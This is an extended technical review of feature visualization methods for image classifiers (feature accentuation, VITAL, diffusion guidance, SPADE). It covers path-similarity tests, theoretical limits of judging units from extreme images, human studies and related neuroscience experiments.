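An accentuation starts from a photograph x₀, called the seed, and searches for the image x that maximizes

f(x) − λ‖h(x) − h(x₀)‖.

Here f(x) is the target unit's activation, h(x) is the list of all activations in an early layer, and the bars denote the straight-line distance between two lists. The number λ controls how strongly the objective penalizes departures from the seed's activations. With λ = 0 the search is unconstrained, and with a very large λ the photograph hardly changes.

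In the toy network T = A + B, a photograph of a cat gave A = 4 and B = 0.2. Suppose the penalty keeps the two activations within a distance of about 4.2 from these values. T then increases most when both rise by 3, which gives A = 7, B = 3.2 and T = 10.2. A supplies 69 percent of this response, compared with about 5 percent for the image optimized from noise, which also had a lower T. The penalty now penalizes equal increases in A and B equally, so the search is less likely to favor B just because small pixel changes raise it steeply. But B's share still grows from 5 percent in the photograph to 31 percent, so the penalty limits the change of path but doesn't prevent it.

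Earlier attempts to optimize images starting from photographs had worked poorly in ordinary networks. Strange patterns spread across the whole picture unless pixel values were constrained, and then the picture changed too little for anyone to notice. *Feature Accentuation* illustrates the problem with pixel values by comparing two uniform grey images, with pixel values 100 and 110, to a third with alternating stripes of both values. The striped image differs from each uniform one in only half of its pixels, so in pixel distance it is closer to both than they are to each other. But units that detect edges respond only to the stripes, so in an early layer the uniform images are closer to each other than to the striped one. A penalty on early activations therefore discourages faint patterns much more strongly than a penalty on pixel values does.

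At each step, the program applies the same random crops and noise to the seed and to the current image before comparing them. It does this 16 times and averages the results. The useful range of λ differs a lot between networks but much less between photographs shown to the same network, so a researcher can usually choose λ once per network.

### The path test

The researchers tested accentuations on Inception-V1. They picked 50 random classes and used the 1,751 validation photographs from those classes that the network classified correctly. They accentuated each photograph towards its own class for 100 steps, once for each of five values of λ (0, 1, 2, 5 and 10). The penalty applied to the layer mixed3a, the first of the network's nine Inception modules.

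They then computed the Pearson correlation between each accentuation and the photographs of its class at each layer, and compared it with the correlation among the photographs. They left out each accentuation's own seed because including it would have trivially raised the correlation.

Conventional visualizations scored low in most layers, as Geirhos and colleagues also found. Moderately regularized accentuations correlated more strongly with the photographs of their class than those photographs did with one another.

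With λ = 0, accentuations drifted away from natural images towards something like a conventional visualization, so starting from a photograph isn't enough. A large λ gave excellent scores in the early layers but worse ones in the late layers, probably because it keeps the early activations close to a real photograph's but limits how much the optimization can strengthen the class features that raise the late scores. As λ grows without bound, the accentuation becomes identical to the seed and scores the same as an ordinary photograph in every layer.

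The network, the target units and the starting photographs were the same for every λ, so the differences in path must come from the penalty. This is good evidence that low path similarity depends on the method used to make the image, at least for class units in this network.

However, the test covers an easy case, because Inception-V1 already classified every seed correctly and the search only had to strengthen features that were there. *Feature Accentuation* also shows an iguana accentuated towards "school bus", a class that the photograph strongly inhibits. Here the search has to create features that the photograph lacks, and it may do so through units that photographs of buses rarely activate. The path test includes no such images and no accentuations of hidden units, although the same paper uses accentuations of 50 hidden units, with a λ of only 0.1, in an experiment with human participants.

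### How a score can exceed the natural baseline

*Feature Accentuation* calls its best images "super-natural" because they resemble photographs of a class more than those photographs resemble each other. A simple calculation shows that we should expect this, even though it sounds paradoxical.

Each activation in a layer can be modeled as s + n, where all photographs of the class share s, and n is specific to one photograph. If s and n are independent and have the same variance, v, then the covariance between two photographs is v, because they have only s in common. Each photograph has a total variance of 2v, so the two correlate at v/(2v) = 0.5. An image whose activations are s alone also has a covariance of v with any photograph of the class, but its own variance is only v, so the correlation is v/√(v × 2v) = 1/√2, or about 0.71.

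An accentuation doesn't even need to remove what is peculiar to its seed. Strengthening the shared part is enough:

| Activations of the image | Correlation with a photograph of the class |
| --- | --- |
| s + n (another photograph) | 0.50 |
| 2s + n | 0.63 |
| 3s + n | 0.67 |
| s alone | 0.71 |

The upper limit doesn't depend on this model. If N photographs correlate with each other at r on average, the highest average correlation any list of activations can have with them is √(r + (1 − r)/N), which is close to √r for a large class. In a layer where photographs correlate at 0.2, the limit is about 0.45, more than twice the natural baseline.

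Any good prototype, including Tagade and Rumbelow's, can therefore beat the baseline. Beating it is evidence that an image is typical, not that the network processes it more naturally, and this is also true for accentuations.

Two additions would make such scores easier to interpret. Researchers could average the activations of half the photographs in a class and correlate the result with the other half, which would show roughly how high a prototype can score in each layer. They could also report how many individual photographs score as high as the accentuations do, because the baseline is only an average and a very typical photograph will exceed it too.

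### When the penalty optimizes the test

An accentuation made with a penalty on activations is partly optimized for what the path test measures, so a high score is weaker evidence that it follows natural paths than the same score would be for an image made without the penalty.

If every accentuation stayed identical to its seed, leaving out the seed would make the average score equal the same-class baseline. Copying the seed therefore can't explain a higher average, but it can explain a score near the baseline, since an unchanged photograph would pass the test. A convincing result would include each seed's score, its accentuation's score, and how much the target's activation rose from seed to accentuation.

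One could also test only the layers that the penalty doesn't cover, but that test isn't fully independent of the penalty. In Inception-V1 no connection bypasses mixed3a, so two images that matched exactly there would also match in every later layer. If they match only approximately, later layers can still differ enough to fail the test. The adversarial pandas, for example, had nearly the same early activations as the original photographs, but the network classified them as monkeys. Such a failure is less likely when the target is the seed's own class.

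A cleaner version would penalize a random half of the channels in mixed3a and measure path similarity in the other half. If both halves scored equally high, the penalty would have preserved more than the activations it directly controlled. The researchers did try moving the penalty to other layers, but this had only a small effect on path similarity, with slightly worse results for the earliest and latest layers they tried. The high scores therefore don't depend on one particular layer, though every version still tied the image to its seed.

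The seed also supplies a background, smooth areas and a subject in a plausible position, which raise correlations with photographs of any class. Comparing accentuations with photographs of the wrong class would correct for this, as it would for conventional visualizations.

The most important control is to measure contributions, because the penalty depends on how far activations move, not on how much each movement affects the target. In the earlier layer with weights (1, 1, 1, 10), raising unit 4 adds no more to the penalty than raising unit 1 by the same amount, but it adds ten times as much to the response. A search with this penalty will put nearly all of the change into unit 4, which is inactive on the photograph, and the correlation will barely change.

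So an accentuation could pass the path test and still produce most of its extra activation through a dormant unit. Tracing effective paths, or silencing the units that the response to photographs depends on, would detect this. Penalizing contributions instead of activations might prevent it, but contributions would then no longer be an independent test.

### Matching whole distributions of activations

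Görgün and colleagues replace activation maximization with VITAL, a method that searches for an image whose activations in each channel have the same distribution as those of real reference images. For a class unit, the references are 50 random training photographs of the class.

A small invented example with one channel of four positions shows the procedure:

1. Record the channel's activations for the reference photographs. Here, two photographs give (0, 9, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 7, 1).
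2. Sort each list from lowest to highest, which gives (0, 0, 0, 9) and (0, 0, 1, 7), and average them to get (0, 0, 0.5, 8).
3. Record the activations for the current image, say (3, 2, 5, 4).
4. Assign the highest reference value to the position where the image's activation is highest, the next highest value to the next position, and so on. The targets are (0, 0, 8, 0.5).
5. Change the image to reduce the average squared difference from the targets, which is now about 8.6.

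A motif that fills the whole image, with activations of (9, 9, 9, 9), would have a difference of about 59, so the procedure discourages repetition. For class images, the procedure applies to five layers at once.

ResNet-50 assigned 99.9 percent of VITAL's class images to the intended class, compared with 21.3 percent of the Fourier visualizations. MACO, which fixes the strengths of an image's waves at values typical of photographs and adjusts only their positions, reached 29.4 percent. Giving an image realistic proportions of broad and fine waves is evidently not enough to make the network process it normally. In the second-to-last layer, VITAL's images of the five dog breeds fell in the middle of the clusters of real photographs, whereas the Fourier images had landed away from all the clusters.

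The position of the Fourier images may be compatible with the late rise in path similarity on Inception-V1, even though the two seem to conflict. A normalized score can rise well above 0 while the visualizations still form a separate group. Dog breeds also share many features, so a visualization needs a closer match to land in the right cluster than to resemble crocodiles more than pizza.

Görgün and colleagues also optimized their Fourier images differently, using random crops about a quarter the size of the image, whereas the 2017 recipe only shifts, rotates and slightly rescales the image. An image optimized through small crops may look like a crowd of small motifs when the network processes it whole. This could partly explain why so few Fourier images produced the right class.

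Another result suggests that this baseline was weak. For 90 hidden units in ResNet-50, they compared each unit's activation on its visualizations with its activation on the 50 photographs that excite it most. A randomly chosen Fourier visualization activated the unit more strongly than a randomly chosen photograph from this set 31 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for a VITAL image. Because the Fourier images usually activated units less than the top photographs did, they may tell us little about visualizations that drive a unit to extreme levels. The late rise may be particular to Inception-V1, or to visualizations that activate their target more strongly. Running the original path test on ResNet-50 with both kinds of Fourier image would settle this.

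VITAL has its own version of the circularity problem. One of the five matched layers is the last convolutional stage of ResNet-50, whose channel averages determine the class scores, as in Inception-V1. Sorting a list doesn't change its average, so an image that matched the targets perfectly would have an embedding equal to the average of its reference photographs' embeddings. (In the example, the photographs' channel averages are 2.25 and 2, and the average of the targets is 2.125.) Its score for each class would then be the average of the photographs' scores. It would therefore almost automatically be classified correctly and fall in the middle of the cluster.

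This explanation fits an experiment in which Görgün and colleagues added 20 photographs from outside the class to the reference set. The network still classified 99.9 percent of the resulting images correctly, but their FID, which measures distance from real images, rose from 59 to 113. Classification accuracy is therefore a poor indicator of whether an image resembles the photographs of its class inside the network.

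Matching each channel separately also ignores how channels combine. Suppose one channel responds to eyes and another to fur. A later unit computes ReLU(eyes + fur − 10) at each position, so it responds only where both are strong. A photograph gives (9, 0, 0, 0) in both channels, so the later unit responds with 8 at the first position. An image with (9, 0, 0, 0) for eyes and (0, 0, 0, 9) for fur matches both distributions, but the later unit stays at 0. Matching several layers reduces this problem, because the later unit may be in one of them, but probably doesn't remove it. Görgün and colleagues acknowledge that VITAL has difficulty with complex spatial arrangements.

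For hidden units, VITAL also weights activations by relevance, an estimate of how much each one contributes to the target. It computes relevance with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the target's response backwards through the network and divides it among earlier units. Weighting by relevance comes closer to matching the path as defined by contributions, because a background channel that is active but irrelevant no longer affects the image much.

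The main class images, including those in the 99.9 percent result, don't use this weighting, so they match all activations, whether or not these affect the class score. When Görgün and colleagues added relevance weighting for a mushroom class, the visualization concentrated on the cap and the colour of the spore print, while the unweighted version showed more of the mushroom. An unweighted VITAL image can contain grass just because the reference photographs do, so it lacks an advantage once claimed for optimized images, that everything in them is there because it raises the unit's activation.

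In their appendix, Görgün and colleagues repeat the embedding plot for other networks, match individual blocks of ResNet-50 and vary the reference photographs, but they don't test the path layer by layer. The original path test would be reasonably informative for VITAL, because the test compares activations position by position and VITAL doesn't match positions. It would be most informative at the layers between the matched ones.

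### Using a diffusion model to keep images natural

*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* constrains its visualizations with a diffusion model that is separate from the network under study. The diffusion model generates an image by starting from noise and removing a little of it at each step. At each step, the method estimates the finished image, computes how to raise the target's activation on that estimate, and nudges the image in that direction.

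Ideally, this produces images with probability proportional to

p(x) · exp(β s(x)),

where p(x) is the image's probability under the diffusion model, s(x) is the target's activation and β sets the strength of the guidance. With β = 0.5, an image whose activation is 6 higher than another's gets a boost about 20 times as large. It will still be rare if the diffusion model considers it extremely improbable.

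The visualizations target features of DINOv3, a network that Meta trained on unlabeled images. Each feature is a pattern of activations in one layer that a second, smaller network extracted. For 100 random features, guided diffusion produced an average activation of 16.2, close to MACO's 16.5, and its images scored higher than MACO's on two automatic measures of image quality.

The experiments don't test whether the images follow natural paths, and a realistic appearance doesn't guarantee that they do. The adversarial panda also looked like an ordinary photograph. This method would be particularly good to test because the only internal activation in its objective is the target's, so high path similarity in earlier layers would not be a direct product of the optimization. The researchers also matched activation levels across methods, so a stronger response alone could not explain a difference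 in path similarity.

The diffusion model adds its own biases to the images. When the researchers used one trained only on faces, image quality fell noticeably. Even a broadly trained model may add natural surroundings that the target doesn't respond to, which would raise path similarity without revealing anything about the target. Measuring path similarity for images that the same model generates without guidance would show how much of the similarity comes from such surroundings.

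Strong guidance also moves the images away from what the diffusion model normally produces. For one feature, the distance from unguided images, measured with a statistic called KID, rose from about 30 at an average activation of 6 to 65 at an average of 16. Some of this shift is unavoidable, because unguided images hardly activated the feature. It would still be sensible to measure path similarity at several levels of guidance, as the accentuation test did with λ.

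### Restricting the network to one photograph's connections

Instead of constraining the image, Moakhar, Iofinova and colleagues (2023), in *SPADE*, constrain the network. They choose a photograph, create randomly cropped, recoloured and partly masked versions of it, and record the inputs X and outputs Y of every layer. For each layer they then look for new weights W that minimize

‖WX − Y‖²

while leaving only a set fraction of the weights nonzero. The pruned network computes nearly the same thing as the original on this photograph, but with far fewer connections. In the final layers of ResNet-50, they could sometimes remove 95 percent or more. They then optimize a visualization in the pruned network by the usual method.

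In the toy network, pruning to a single connection keeps the one from A and raises its weight from 1 to 1.05, which reproduces the response of 4.2 exactly. The search can then no longer raise T through B, no matter how easily pixel changes raise B.

Moakhar and colleagues demonstrate the effect with a small network that classifies points on a plane. The positive points fill two separate circles, one larger than the other. Standard visualizations of the output unit always landed near the center of the larger circle. After the researchers pruned the network using a point from the smaller circle, the visualizations landed in that circle instead, so the choice of example determined which circle the visualization showed.

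This is the most direct of the four attempts to make a visualization use the same connections as a photograph, but the result applies primarily to the pruned network. The original network still has the connections that pruning removed, and the new image may activate them. Suppose the response is T = A − C, where C is 0 on the photograph. Pruning removes C without changing the response to the photograph, so the search can produce an image that raises both A and C. If that image gives A = 9 and C = 8, the pruned network responds with 9 and the original with 1.

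Moakhar and colleagues evaluate these visualizations mainly by how well they help people find the part of a photograph that matters to the original network. They say SPADE isn't designed to "elucidate a pathway (or circuit)", and they don't compare internal paths. A simple way to do so would be to run each visualization through the unpruned network, check that it still activates the target, and then measure path similarity and contributions there.

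They also leave testing SPADE on the tampered networks of Geirhos and colleagues to future work. SPADE should do well on the ResNet-50 with added units that only visualizations activate, because pruning can disconnect those units without changing the response to the photograph. If visualizations from the pruned network still showed the misleading pattern, something in the procedure would be leaving the separate path open.

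## Judging a unit's typical function from an extreme image

Many published visualizations predate these newer methods, and anyone who uses them still has to decide what they reveal. Step by step, the argument that Geirhos and colleagues make against them is:

1. People offer feature visualizations as explanations of how a network processes natural images.
2. A visualization can explain that processing only if it takes a similar path through the network.
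3. In Inception-V1, visualizations take a different path through most of the layers.
4. Therefore, visualizations don't explain how Inception-V1 processes natural images.

Premise 1 is true of some uses of visualizations. Geirhos and colleagues support it with a list of statements from the literature, and several of these are claims to explain how the network builds up its response. Others are weaker, such as the statement that gradient ascent can find an input that causes a certain behavior. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that "explain" and "understand" are vague and that not everyone will share their definition.

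Premise 3 has reasonable support for class units in this one network. But the test measured which units were active, not which contributed to the class score. Part of the low similarity could also come from the position of features or from a general difference between visualizations and photographs. Applying premise 3 to hidden units is an extrapolation from the result for class units.

Premise 2 is the most debatable, because whether it's true depends on what we want the visualization to explain.

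### Three claims about one picture

Someone who sees a visualization full of feathers could conclude any of three things:

- Sufficiency: the picture contains something that is enough to activate the unit.
- Typicality: the picture shows what activates the unit in natural images.
- Mechanism: the picture shows how earlier layers compute the unit's response to natural images.

A researcher can confirm that an image is sufficient to activate a unit by running it through the network and measuring the activation, whatever path the processing takes. A claim about mechanism, however, is a claim about that path. If a visualization activates the unit through earlier units that contribute little when the network processes photographs, tracing it will identify the wrong units for explaining the response to photographs. Premise 2 is therefore false for claims about sufficiency and nearly true by definition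 for claims about mechanism.

Typicality is less clear-cut. Geirhos and colleagues built a unit for which sufficiency holds and typicality fails. Call it U. It receives input from a unit D that responds to donuts and a unit F that responds to feathers. It also depends on E, the small classifier that outputs 1 for photographs and 0 for visualizations:

U = ReLU(D − kE) + ReLU(F + kE − k).

Here k is a constant at least as large as any activation of D or F. With k = 100 and some made-up activations, the circuit works like this:

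| Input | D | F | E | Donut term | Feather term | U |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Photograph of feathers | 1 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Photograph of a donut | 8 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Visualization of U | 12 | 0.5 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 12 |

The visualization shows a donut and activates U strongly, but U does not respond to donuts in photographs. The problem would be hard to detect from the network's ordinary performance. When Geirhos and colleagues added such circuits to the whole last layer of Inception-V1, its accuracy fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 percent.

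A visualization can still show correctly what a unit responds to when it activates the unit along a different path from natural images. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues traced a unit that responds to dog heads facing either way, through two mirrored chains of earlier units. The visualization of such a unit might show a head facing left. If a researcher compared it only with photographs of heads facing right, which activate the unit through the other chain, path similarity could be low in the layers that contain the two chains. But someone who concluded from the visualization that the unit responds to dog heads would be right.

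A failed path test is therefore evidence that a visualization does not show the typical cause, but this evidence is weaker the more often good visualizations, those that do show it, also fail. Suppose half of all visualizations are good and 90 percent of the misleading ones fail the test. If 40 percent of the good ones also fail, a failure lowers the probability that a visualization is good from 50 percent to about 31 percent. If 80 percent of the good ones fail, the probability falls only to about 47 percent.

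These rates are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones. Class units would be a good place to start, because their labels give the right answer. One could ask people to name the class from each visualization and check whether the ones they name correctly have higher path similarity. The published curve averages over all ten classes, so it can't show this.

### The case for continued use

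Visualizations do activate their units. Their paths also resemble those of natural images more closely in late layers than in earlier ones, which makes them more useful to someone who only wants to know how the last few layers lead to a class score.

The best argument for using extreme images comes from units where other evidence agrees with the picture. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) studied ten units in mixed3b, the module after mixed3a in Inception-V1. Each unit's visualization shows curves in a different orientation. The researchers asked whether such extreme images represent a unit's ordinary behavior, since the unit could behave quite differently at lower activations or also respond weakly to something unrelated.

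They examined one of the ten, unit 379, most closely. Cammarata labelled more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly each activated the unit. He sorted them into curves like the one in the visualization, imperfect curves, curves with a very different orientation, and images without a curve. The strongest activations came from the first group and weaker ones from imperfect curves. Activations near zero came mostly from straight lines or images without arcs, and curves with a very different orientation inhibited the unit most. The response fell gradually as images became less like the visualization.

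But the unit is active in only 11 percent of cases, and strong activations are extremely rare. If every case counts equally, the unit typically responds weakly to something that Cammarata didn't label as a curve. The researchers therefore also weighted each activation by its size. An activation of 500 that occurs once in 1,000 cases adds 0.5 to the unit's average output, as much as an activation of 10 that occurs fifty times as often. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55 percent of the output.

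They attribute the rest to labelling errors and noisy images, and found subtle curves in many of the images that Cammarata had labelled as something else. This explanation is plausible, but the later inspection is weaker evidence than the blind labels. The result also depends on what "typical" means. Curves make up a small minority of the cases that activate the unit but account for slightly more than half of its total output, and output seems more relevant to understanding the unit's effect on later layers.

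The researchers also calculated the contributions from the previous module to check why particular images activated unit 379. Many of the photographs that activate it most strongly show clocks, but the contributions indicate that it responds to the curves in these images rather than to clocks. However, the researchers displayed the contributions as feature visualizations of the contributing units, so this check depends partly on the technique it's meant to support.

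Their drawings of curves don't have this problem, because they were made without gradient ascent. The researchers varied the radius and orientation of simple curves and measured the unit's response to each. The best drawings activated the unit up to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs, and their curvature and orientation resembled those in the visualization. The drawings also showed a weakness, because barely visible changes to them could move the activation by several standard deviations.

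The evidence for how the curve units work comes from the network's weights, and a visualization of unit 379 couldn't have provided it. *Curve Circuits* (2021) describes how researchers worked out the curve-detecting algorithm from Inception-V1's weights and then built a small network by hand to carry it out. The hand-built curve units respond much like the trained ones to drawn curves of many radii and orientations.

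Cammarata and colleagues argue that if every method supports the same account of a unit, they are unlikely to be missing something big. This seems right for unit 379, and the claim that the visualization shows its typical function is well supported. That claim is also compatible with the low path similarity that Geirhos and colleagues found. They studied class units at the end of the network, whereas unit 379 is in mixed3b, which has only a few layers before it, so its visualization has far fewer layers in which to take a different path.

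### Why the agreement has to be shown unit by unit

Curve detectors are unusually easy to check because they are close to the input and a program can draw curves of every radius and orientation. Drawing every kind of school bus would be much harder. Even so, Cammarata and colleagues expected to need a week to understand this family of units and spent months on it. They add that the basics were clear at first glance, as they usually are for other families.

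However, first impressions can be wrong. In one of their own examples, unit 406 in the next module, mixed4a, appears to detect upward-facing curves, with some confusing responses at two other angles. Photographs show that it detects the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle.

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert give a similar example in *Feature Visualization*. Unit 143 in mixed4a seems to respond mainly to the texture of fur, but a single visualization of it shows eyes and downward-curving edges, which might suggest that it detects the tops of dogs' heads. When the researchers optimized several images at once and rewarded them for being different, some had no eyes and one had upward-curving edges. Photographs that activated the unit broadly confirmed that it responds mainly to fur texture, and one of them showed a spoon with a colour and texture similar to dog fur.

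In both cases the first picture was of some use but needed correcting, so we can't judge from the success with unit 379 whether to trust the next visualization. Geirhos and colleagues argue more generally that people may interpret some units correctly from their visualizations, but that there is currently no way to know in advance which ones.

In an appendix, Geirhos and colleagues report what they call preliminary evidence that units tended to be easier for people to interpret when the search for a visualization began along a straighter path. For each of 84 units in Inception-V1, they started visualizations from 20 photographs that activated the unit strongly and measured how much the direction of the search changed from one step to the next. Over the first few steps, the turning angle had a rank correlation of −0.36 with the interpretability score, which leaves most of the variation unexplained.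 A measure of straightness over the whole search had a correlation of only 0.02.

### Two units with the same extremes

Even if a visualization takes a completely natural path, it shows only what activates a unit most. To see how little this can reveal, replace the image with a single number x between 0 and 1 and consider two units:

- f₁(x) is 0 up to x = 0.5, and 2x − 1 after that.
- f₂(x) is 2x up to x = 0.5, and 1 after that.

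| x | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| f₁(x) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| f₂(x) | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both units have a minimum of 0 at x = 0 and a maximum of 1 at x = 1. (The flat parts contain other minima and maxima, but a very slight tilt would make the ones at the ends unique.) Suppose that natural images lie between 0.4 and 0.6. Then f₁ is at most 0.2 on them and f₂ is at least 0.8. Someone who knew only the extremes couldn't tell which unit responds strongly to natural images.

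Geirhos and colleagues use functions like these to prove that, for neural networks in general, no rule for predicting a unit's response from its extremes alone can guarantee a smaller error than guessing the midpoint between its minimum and maximum. That guess can be off by up to half the range. The extremes can't even guarantee a correct answer about whether the response to a new image is closer to the maximum or the minimum. They fully determine only very simple functions, such as a straight line with one input.

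Two different linear functions of the same two inputs can reach their maximum on the same image and their minimum on the same image. Let x₁ be the amount of fur in an image and x₂ the amount of sky, both between 0 and 1. One unit computes x₁, and another computes 1 − x₂. An image with fur and no sky (x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0) gives both units their maximum, and an image with sky and no fur (x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1) gives both their minimum. But an image with both fur and sky (x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1) gives 1 for the first unit and 0 for the second.

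These are worst-case results. Geirhos and colleagues note that their counterexamples are simple enough for ordinary training to produce, but they leave open how often it does. Someone who sees a curve in a visualization assumes that slightly flatter curves will activate the unit a bit less, which turned out to be true for unit 379.

Extreme images are a problem for judging a unit's typical function even if the network processes them along the same paths as other natural images. The photographs that activate a unit most should meet that condition, since they are natural images, but like optimized visualizations they show only the top of the unit's range. Geirhos and colleagues note that their proofs extend to such photographs.

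Optimizing an image for a moderate response instead of an extreme one could help show a unit's typical function. The input that produces a response of 0.5 is x = 0.75 for f₁ and x = 0.25 for f₂, so one additional image distinguishes them. *Using deep learning to probe the neural code for images* applies this idea to cells in the primary visual cortex, starting with noise and adjusting the pixels until a model predicts a chosen firing rate. Many different images produce the same moderate response in a real network, and it may still process some of them along unnatural paths. It would therefore be sensible to use several such images and compare each with photographs that activate the unit equally strongly.

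### What people can predict from the pictures

If visualizations are informative about a unit's typical function, they should help people predict how it responds to photographs. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2021) tested this with units from intermediate layers in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualizations*. Participants saw reference images that activated a unit very strongly and others that activated it very weakly, then decided which of two new photographs activated the unit strongly.

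| Reference images | Correct answers | Correct answers with one reference image |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Synthetic | 82 ± 4% | 65 ± 5% |
| Natural | 92 ± 2% | 73 ± 4% |

Participants did better than the 50 percent expected from guessing, so the visualizations clearly helped. But they made more than twice as many errors with visualizations as with natural images, and were slower and less confident. Natural images worked better in most layers, for experts and lay people, and for hand-picked and randomly picked units.

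The 82 percent accuracy is evidence that visualizations provide some information about responses to natural images. It's limited support for typicality because the task was deliberately made easy, with one photograph that activated the unit extremely strongly and another that activated it extremely weakly. The result doesn't show whether people could rank photographs with more ordinary activations, which is where f₁ and f₂ would differ.

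Geirhos and colleagues call the path difference a candidate explanation for the advantage of natural images, but there are others. Borowski and colleagues describe the task as essentially asking which of the new photographs looks more like the strongly activating references, and photographs are easier to compare with other photographs than optimized images are. Reference photographs can also contain clues that don't affect the unit. If a unit responds to dogs and all the reference photographs show dogs on grass, a participant can choose the right photograph because of the grass, which would raise accuracy without any better understanding of the unit.

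The human experiment also tested hidden units, while the path test covered only class units, so we don't know whether the visualizations that participants saw took unusual paths. Measuring path similarity for the same hidden units would test this directly. If path differences cause the advantage of natural images, that advantage should be largest for the units with the lowest path similarity.

Zimmermann and colleagues later tested whether visualizations help people understand what causes a unit to respond. They covered part of a photograph in one of two places and asked people which version activated the unit more strongly. For example, someone who knew that a unit responded to the dog in a photograph would expect covering the dog to matter more than covering the grass. Geirhos and colleagues quote the study's conclusion that there was no evidence that visualizations gave people a better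 causal understanding than simple alternatives did. This is a problem for the argument that optimized images separate causes from things that merely occur alongside them. The argument may be right in principle, but people don't seem to benefit much in practice.

### Optimized images in the brain

Neuroscientists face a similar problem when they optimize images to activate brain cells. They can't calculate gradients through a real brain, so they train a network to predict its responses and optimize the image on that network. They can then test the image on the animal or person. This test is more demanding than running a visualization through the network that produced it, because an image that only exploits a quirk of the model should fail to activate the real cells.

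Walker, Cobos and colleagues (2019), in *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models*, recorded responses from thousands of neurons in the primary visual cortex of mice, trained a convolutional network to predict those responses, and synthesized the image that should excite each neuron most. An earlier version of the paper, *Inception in visual cortex*, reports that these images excited their target cells significantly more than the comparison images did.

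In *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019) used a similar approach in V4, a later visual area in primates. Their images pushed the activity of selected sites beyond naturally occurring levels. The researchers could also control many sites more independently than had been done before, though not perfectly.

Both experiments confirm that an optimized image is sufficient to drive a real neuron. But a response beyond the natural range isn't typical, and its strength doesn't show which other cells produced it. A neuron could fire rapidly because its usual inputs were unusually active or because other inputs became active too. Walker and colleagues also combined each neuron's response over half a second into one number, ignoring its timing, which might have held some clues about the route.

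Wiring data could eventually help. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* combines the same kind of experiment with a map of connections between neurons, and reports that neurons tend to tolerate more variation in an image than the neurons that send them signals do. A wiring map shows the available routes, but researchers would still have to record the earlier cells to find out which routes an optimized image uses.

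In *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*, Shinkle and Lescroart (2025) used fMRI to test how whole regions of the human brain respond to optimized images. In four of five regions, images optimized for that region produced a stronger response than images optimized for other regions. The differences were statistically significant in three regions for one participant and in one region for the other. Because this comparison used only synthetic images, it shows that they were selective but not whether they activated a region more than photographs would. A region's response also combines the activity of many cells, which makes it even harder to infer the path by which an image was processed.

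*Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* reports a model's predictions of how strongly the brain's face area would respond to different images. The predicted response was about four times as large for the optimized stimulus (0.339) as for a single portrait photograph (0.080). The researchers recorded no brain activity, so we don't know whether a real face area would respond the same way.

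Another result from that study shows why response strength is a poor guide to the internal path. The researchers optimized one image for the face area in grayscale and another in colour, and the predicted responses were nearly identical, at 0.339 and 0.343. But the colour image contained fine, unnatural texture that they believe contributed to its response, so the two images may well have produced their responses in different ways.

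The motion area shows how an image's format can limit what it reveals. In the brain, this area typically responds to moving things, but the researchers optimized only still images. The results contained streaks that resemble frozen motion, and the best one produced a predicted response of 0.490, the highest of the seven regions. The streaks are enough to activate the model's motion area and they hint at its usual function, but a still image cannot show actual movement.

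### The cow on the grass

A visualization can also mislead even when the network processes it along the same paths as natural images. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a grass unit whose visualization shows a realistic cow on grass. Plain gradient ascent is unlikely to produce such a picture, because adding a cow doesn't raise the unit's activation.

Methods that keep images natural are more likely to mislead us about a unit's function. A diffusion model may add a cow to an image of grass because the two often occur together, and an accentuation may retain a cow that was in its starting photograph. *Feature Visualization* describes a general tradeoff in which stronger constraints make images more realistic but increase the risk of misleading correlations. The same constraints can raise path similarity, so choosing the method with the best similarity score could make us more likely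 to misjudge the unit.

Testing the cow and the grass separately shows which one the unit responds to. If the unit responds with 8 to a cow on grass, 8 to an empty meadow and 0.2 to a cow on a beach, it detects grass. If photographs of cows on beaches are hard to find, a researcher can paste cows onto other backgrounds, including new patches of grass as a control.

Tracing contributions would help too, because units that respond to the cow would be active but contribute nothing to the target. Looking at the top photographs would not help, since they would all show grass, with or without cows, and a hurried reader could dismiss the ones without cows as exceptions.

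### What to claim and what to check

Geirhos and colleagues advise using visualizations for exploration rather than confirmation, which fits all of these cases. A visualization is a good source of hypotheses about a unit. To confirm a hypothesis, a researcher should use it to predict the unit's response to photographs not used to form it, including some that should not activate the unit. For the fur unit, these photographs might show dogs' heads with hardly any visible fur and furry objects that aren't dogs.

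Geirhos and colleagues also recommend always combining visualizations with other methods, such as photographs from the dataset. They warn that someone with access to the network can manipulate which photographs activate a unit most, so even this combination may be unreliable if the network comes from an untrusted source.

How much a researcher can claim also depends on the path test:

| Path test for this unit | Claims the evidence allows | Claims to avoid | What to check next |
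| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Failed, with scores near the different-class baseline in the middle layers | The picture can activate the unit. Its content is a hypothesis about what does so in photographs. | Earlier layers process photographs as they process this picture. | Check whether feature positions or a general difference from photographs explain the score. Trace contributions. Test the hypothesis on photographs with weak, moderate and strong activations. |
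| Passed, with scores near the same-class baseline | The picture can activate the unit, and the earlier layers respond to it much as they do to photographs. | Everything in the picture matters to the unit, or the same units contribute to its response. | Remove parts of the picture one at a time. Trace contributions. If the method penalized unnatural activations, measure path similarity in channels that the penalty didn't cover. |
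| Passed, but the picture shows things that usually occur together, such as a cow on grass | Something in the picture activates the unit. | The unit detects the most noticeable object. | Measure the response to cows without grass and to grass without cows. |
| Missing | The picture can activate the unit. Other evidence may still support a claim about its typical function. | The picture alone shows the unit's typical function or how earlier layers compute its response. | Compare the picture with photographs across the unit's whole range of activation. Then run the path test with baselines for this unit. |
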